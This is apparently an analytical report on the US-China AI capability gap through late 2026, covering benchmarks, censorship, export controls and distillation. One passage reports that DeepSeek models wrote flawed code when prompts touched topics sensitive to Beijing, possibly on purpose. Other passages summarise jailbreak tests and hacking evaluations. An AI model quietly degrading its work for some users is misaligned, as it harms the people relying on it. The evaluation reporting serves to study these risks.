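Outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks, which is a real weakness in a report that the Commerce Department used to promote American AI. However, private benchmarks prevent developers from training on the questions. The evidence for a US lead also doesn't depend on them, since one of the largest gaps is on Cybench, which is public.

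Hartford also complained, incorrectly, that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. The comparison included gpt-oss, but that was the only open-weight model from outside China. Including more non-Chinese open-weight models would have helped to show whether DeepSeek's poor security was typical of open-weight models or particular to DeepSeek. Hartford attributed the poor security to DeepSeek spending less on safety training.

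Another complaint was that CAISI blurred the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China with the risk of running its models locally. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, so its results on hijacking and jailbreaks apply to people who run DeepSeek on their own machines. Those results don't measure spying, and Hartford is right that CAISI reported no backdoors or data theft by the models.

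The choice of models matters more for the size of the gap. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* pointed out that xAI's Grok was missing, and so were Google's models. Adding them could only have raised the best US score. But CAISI also left out every Chinese developer except DeepSeek, and V3.1 was probably not the best Chinese model at the time. It scored 138.5 on Epoch AI's index, well below the 145.3 of Alibaba's July model. The two were much closer on the Artificial Analysis index, which scores V3.1's reasoning mode separately and gave it 58 to the Alibaba model's 62. CAISI measured DeepSeek's distance from the frontier accurately enough, but China as a whole was somewhat closer.

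### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's next evaluation dealt with part of this problem by testing another company's model. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and NIST judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. The model scored higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics benchmarks.

CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That understates its gain on CVE-Bench, where it scored 14 points higher, but its Cybench score was unchanged. In software engineering and cybersecurity it was still behind GPT-5, which was three months old, and Opus 4, which was almost six months old. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models later that November. Moonshot's success also showed that China no longer depended on DeepSeek for its best models, and CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies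 were working at the domestic frontier.

### Evidence on censorship

The Commission had warned in 2024 that censorship might hold Chinese models back, but it did not measure the censorship. CAISI created its own test, because no standard one existed, and asked the DeepSeek and US models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models, and did so in English as well as Chinese. As Hartford objected, CAISI did not check the US models for an American bias, so the test can't show which country's models are more politically neutral overall.

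Using a larger set of questions, NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, a share similar to R1-0528's. The share was only 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot had apparently satisfied Chinese regulators without making the model much less useful to foreign customers on these subjects.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese government's political line.

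None of this shows that censorship made the models less capable in general. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most censored models in Chinese and still had the top score on SMT 2025. The best evidence of a wider effect comes from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which found in November 2025 that DeepSeek models tended to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, suggested in its title that this might be deliberate. Flawed code alone can't establish intent, because a side effect of political training would look much the same. Still, it seems that training a model to refuse to discuss the Party can affect its programming, but only in unusual prompts.

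### The Commission's report of November 2025

The Commission published its next annual report on 18 November 2025, twelve days after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (Price, 2025) presented it as another unanimous report. In 2024 the Commission had compared the two countries one AI component at a time and put the United States ahead in models. The 2025 report highlighted "interlocking innovation flywheels", in which strength in one part of Chinese industry speeds up progress in neighboring ones.

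Four months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission applied that idea to AI models in *Two Loops*. It wrote that Chinese labs "have narrowed performance gaps" with the top Western language models, a claim about the trend that its 2024 chapter did not make. The evidence supports this claim for the period since the end of 2023, although the narrowing was not steady, since the gap on Epoch AI's index grew again in late 2025.

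*Two Loops* also said that US companies might keep the better models and still lose ground. The Commission argued that if Chinese open models spread through factories, robots and laboratories, China could collect specialised data that American companies would find hard to match. That is still a forecast, but the models were already spreading. Meinhardt and colleagues reported that Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for US developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. The Commission had said in 2024 that many Chinese labs started by building on Meta's Llama, but by late 2025 developers elsewhere were more often building on Chinese models.

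## The gap in 2026 and the dispute over export controls and distillation

By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models on general benchmarks, and probably further behind in hacking. The argument in Washington was mostly about how Chinese developers had come so close, and whether export controls had made much difference.

### Kimi K3's hacking skills

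Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. A week later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each milestone it reaches. The hardest milestone is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading US models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did it for none. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

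The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best US models completed it in six and seven attempts.

These results are preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The US models had a large lead in ability, but an ordinary user might still have got more help with hacking from Kimi K3 than from a US model that refused.

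The lead in exploit development did not last long. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It cites a US developer's finding from September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity, though their example implies a lag of about five months, which is only slightly shorter. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported in July that the UK institute had also found that the gap in hacking skills between closed and open-weight models shrank in 2026.

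### Why the estimates differ

Bloomberg Intelligence reportedly put the score gap between US and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026 and about 3% in October. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models.

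These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap in scores rather than a lag in time. Epoch AI looked only at hacking, where CAISI had also found some of the largest American leads in 2025. Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores, which cover a much wider range of tasks.

Epoch AI's estimate predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released a week later, on 23 October. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material on cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse, so part of any remaining gap in hacking was Moonshot's choice.

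China's lag also shrinks abruptly when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one, so an estimate depends on how recently one was released. A comparison of open-weight models also leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

These estimates cover only released models. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubted these could be released safely. The American lead is therefore probably longer than three months when internal models are included. If US companies hold models back for safety reasons, the gap between public models can shrink without any progress in China. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but no public benchmark compares them with the American ones.

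### Changes to the export controls

The phrase "despite export controls" suggests a fixed barrier. In practice, the US government changed the rules repeatedly after November 2024:

- **December 2024:** The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and of more chipmaking tools. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** In its last days, the Biden administration told chip factories to presume that advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. It also issued a framework that would have limited AI chip sales to most of the world.
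- **April 2025:** The Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 rules. It said in July that it would grant those licences.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration withdrew the worldwide framework before companies had to comply with it.
- **December 2025:** Washington approved exports to China of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, as The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* noted. This was the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20.
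- **November 2026:** The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips.

The last change addressed the cloud loophole that the Commission had described in 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres anywhere in the world that give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

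The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. So for two years after the Commission's warning, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not import. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro both came out before the change, so neither shows its effect.

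### Where Chinese developers found computing power

Some of it came from American chips that Chinese companies had bought before the rules covered them, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used for R1. Some came from licensed sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them. The chips sold that quarter came too late to train Kimi K3.

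Other chips reached China outside the rules. Nvidia has said that export controls effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data centres. But AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported that a Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that used Nvidia's restricted chips. That is a lot of hardware for a single developer, but little compared with what American companies were spending. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere.

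Chinese-made chips are a weaker explanation. The Commission found in November 2026 that processors from Huawei and Cambricon still trailed those from Nvidia and AMD. China was also behind in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software. Domestic chips may still have helped indirectly, because a company that runs finished models on Huawei hardware can keep its Nvidia chips for training. Three Chinese provinces and regions offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, which makes less efficient chips cheaper to use.

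### Efficiency and open publication

Chinese developers had much less computing power than their American rivals. In its March 2026 paper *Two Loops*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission compared the models trained with the most compute in each country in 2025. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, and Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, a ratio of roughly 33 to one. Grok 4 was an unusually large project, so the ratio between typical models was probably smaller.

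Spending was just as uneven. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, according to the Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the Commission used. China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America had estimated China's total at $98 billion, which is still little more than a quarter of what the four American companies invested.

The Commission thought the shortage had pushed Chinese developers to find alternatives to ever-larger training runs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly attributes their pursuit of other kinds of progress to both constraints and government policy. This approach could produce competitive models. In early 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2.

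Efficiency alone doesn't easily explain a narrowing gap, because American developers can adopt the same methods. It explains more if additional compute brings smaller and smaller gains. The Commission argued that this was happening, noting that larger models need ever more compute for each further improvement and that small models can match large ones on some tasks. If the Commission is right, a country with a thirtieth of the compute has a much smaller disadvantage than that fraction suggests.

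Open publication also helps Chinese laboratories. Most of the leading ones publish their models' weights and many of their methods, so advances spread quickly and each laboratory can build on the others' work without repeating it. American companies that read the same papers get some of the benefit, but the big American laboratories keep most of their own weights and methods secret, including from one another.

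### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up, because the stronger model's owner has already paid to discover how to solve the problems. It worked well when DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers. They also concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models, and that American companies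 were helping to supply the data.

In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, often to make small versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models, and using false accounts to get around those terms is not standard practice.

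A US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the public evidence better. The agencies' accusations cover whether distillation happened and on what scale, but not how much it improved the models. Measuring that would require training the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, and no developer has published such a comparison. Distillation also can't explain the engineering that lets Chinese companies train very large models on limited hardware.

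Distillation would explain some of the pattern, though. A company that learns from another's public model has to wait for that model to be released, so distillation should produce a short lag that rarely disappears. Imitation of published ideas would produce a similar lag.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might also explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. One possible reason is that the public versions of US models have safeguards that block much hacking work, which would leave fewer answers to copy. But these safeguards did not obviously hinder K3.1 Pro, which was far better at hacking three months later.

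### Whether the controls slowed China down

The gap can narrow even if export controls are working. Suppose that China's lag falls from 12 months to six while controls are in force. If it would have fallen to two months without them, the controls are adding four months to the lag. If it would have fallen to six months anyway, they are adding nothing. The gap halves in both cases, so judging the controls requires an estimate of what the lag would have been if Chinese companies could buy chips freely.

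Nobody can observe how China would have done without the export controls, but there is some evidence. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's Hopper chips when the US government allowed them to, even though Nvidia had newer ones, and they rented Nvidia hardware abroad. They would have had little reason to do either if domestic chips had been good enough, which suggests that the controls did restrict them.

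Export controls explain only part of the difference in computing power. Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, as the Commission noted, so AI companies there have less revenue to spend on data centres. Even with unrestricted access to chips, China would probably have had less compute than the United States.

The export controls probably lengthened China's lag, but the evidence is not good enough to estimate by how many months. The strongest argument against them is that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient and encouraged Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry. Those effects may matter in the long run, particularly if Chinese chips become competitive, but for models released by 2026, they seem unlikely to have outweighed the loss of access to chips. Developers with plenty of chips can still look for efficient methods, and price competition would have given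 them a reason to.

Some analysts expect the lag to grow again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) forecast a lag of up to nine months and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. The forecast is reasonable. Within a few days in November 2026, Washington restricted rented chips and Nvidia said it had stopped its licensed Hopper shipments. If American companies also keep their best models to themselves, Chinese developers will have less to distil. Training takes months, so Raschka's estimate in early December was too early to show any effect of these restrictions.

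Much depends on whether the US government keeps to its new course. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, contrasts strict enforcement with relaxing export controls in exchange for concessions from Beijing, and considers something in between more likely. The report places recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, at the centre of the debate. A lead in computing power could become much more valuable if AI systems do most of the research.

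### The Commission's view in 2026

*Two Loops* found that the best closed US models were still a step ahead on important benchmarks, but that the gap had "narrowed dramatically" in 2025. This summary omits the widening late in the year. The paper also makes an error about dependence on American models, describing R1 as built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 rather than on DeepSeek's own V3.

The title refers to two ways in which China could improve its AI. In the digital loop, developers release open models, people around the world use and modify them, and the developers learn from the results. In the physical loop, developers improve AI with the specialised data that factories, robots and laboratories generate when they use it. Export controls mainly affect the digital loop, because training a frontier model takes far more advanced chips than running a small open model in a factory. The Commission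 concluded that even successful controls on training might not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI. The argument about chips is sound, but the value of the data remains unproven.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission returned to the subject on 18 November in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Chapter 8, *Silicon to Sovereignty*, covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology "from wafer to weights". The Commission gave export controls more credit than it had in 2024, calling the gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips", as Stan reported. It also found that China was trying to get around the controls to obtain chips for its military, and that Chinese companies were remotely using chips in other countries.

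According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. It also proposed independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models used in the United States in critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. Companies would have to disclose more about where their models came from.

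### American companies that build on Chinese models

In 2024, the Commission worried about how American open models helped China. By 2026, American companies were also building on Chinese ones. The House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

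The committees found that low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drove this adoption, and that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December. Raschka estimated that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This dependence is weaker than reliance on a foreign chip supplier because nobody can recall a downloaded model. But a company still needs someone to provide the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In November, the Trump administration was considering whether to require American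 companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use, AsiaOne reported.
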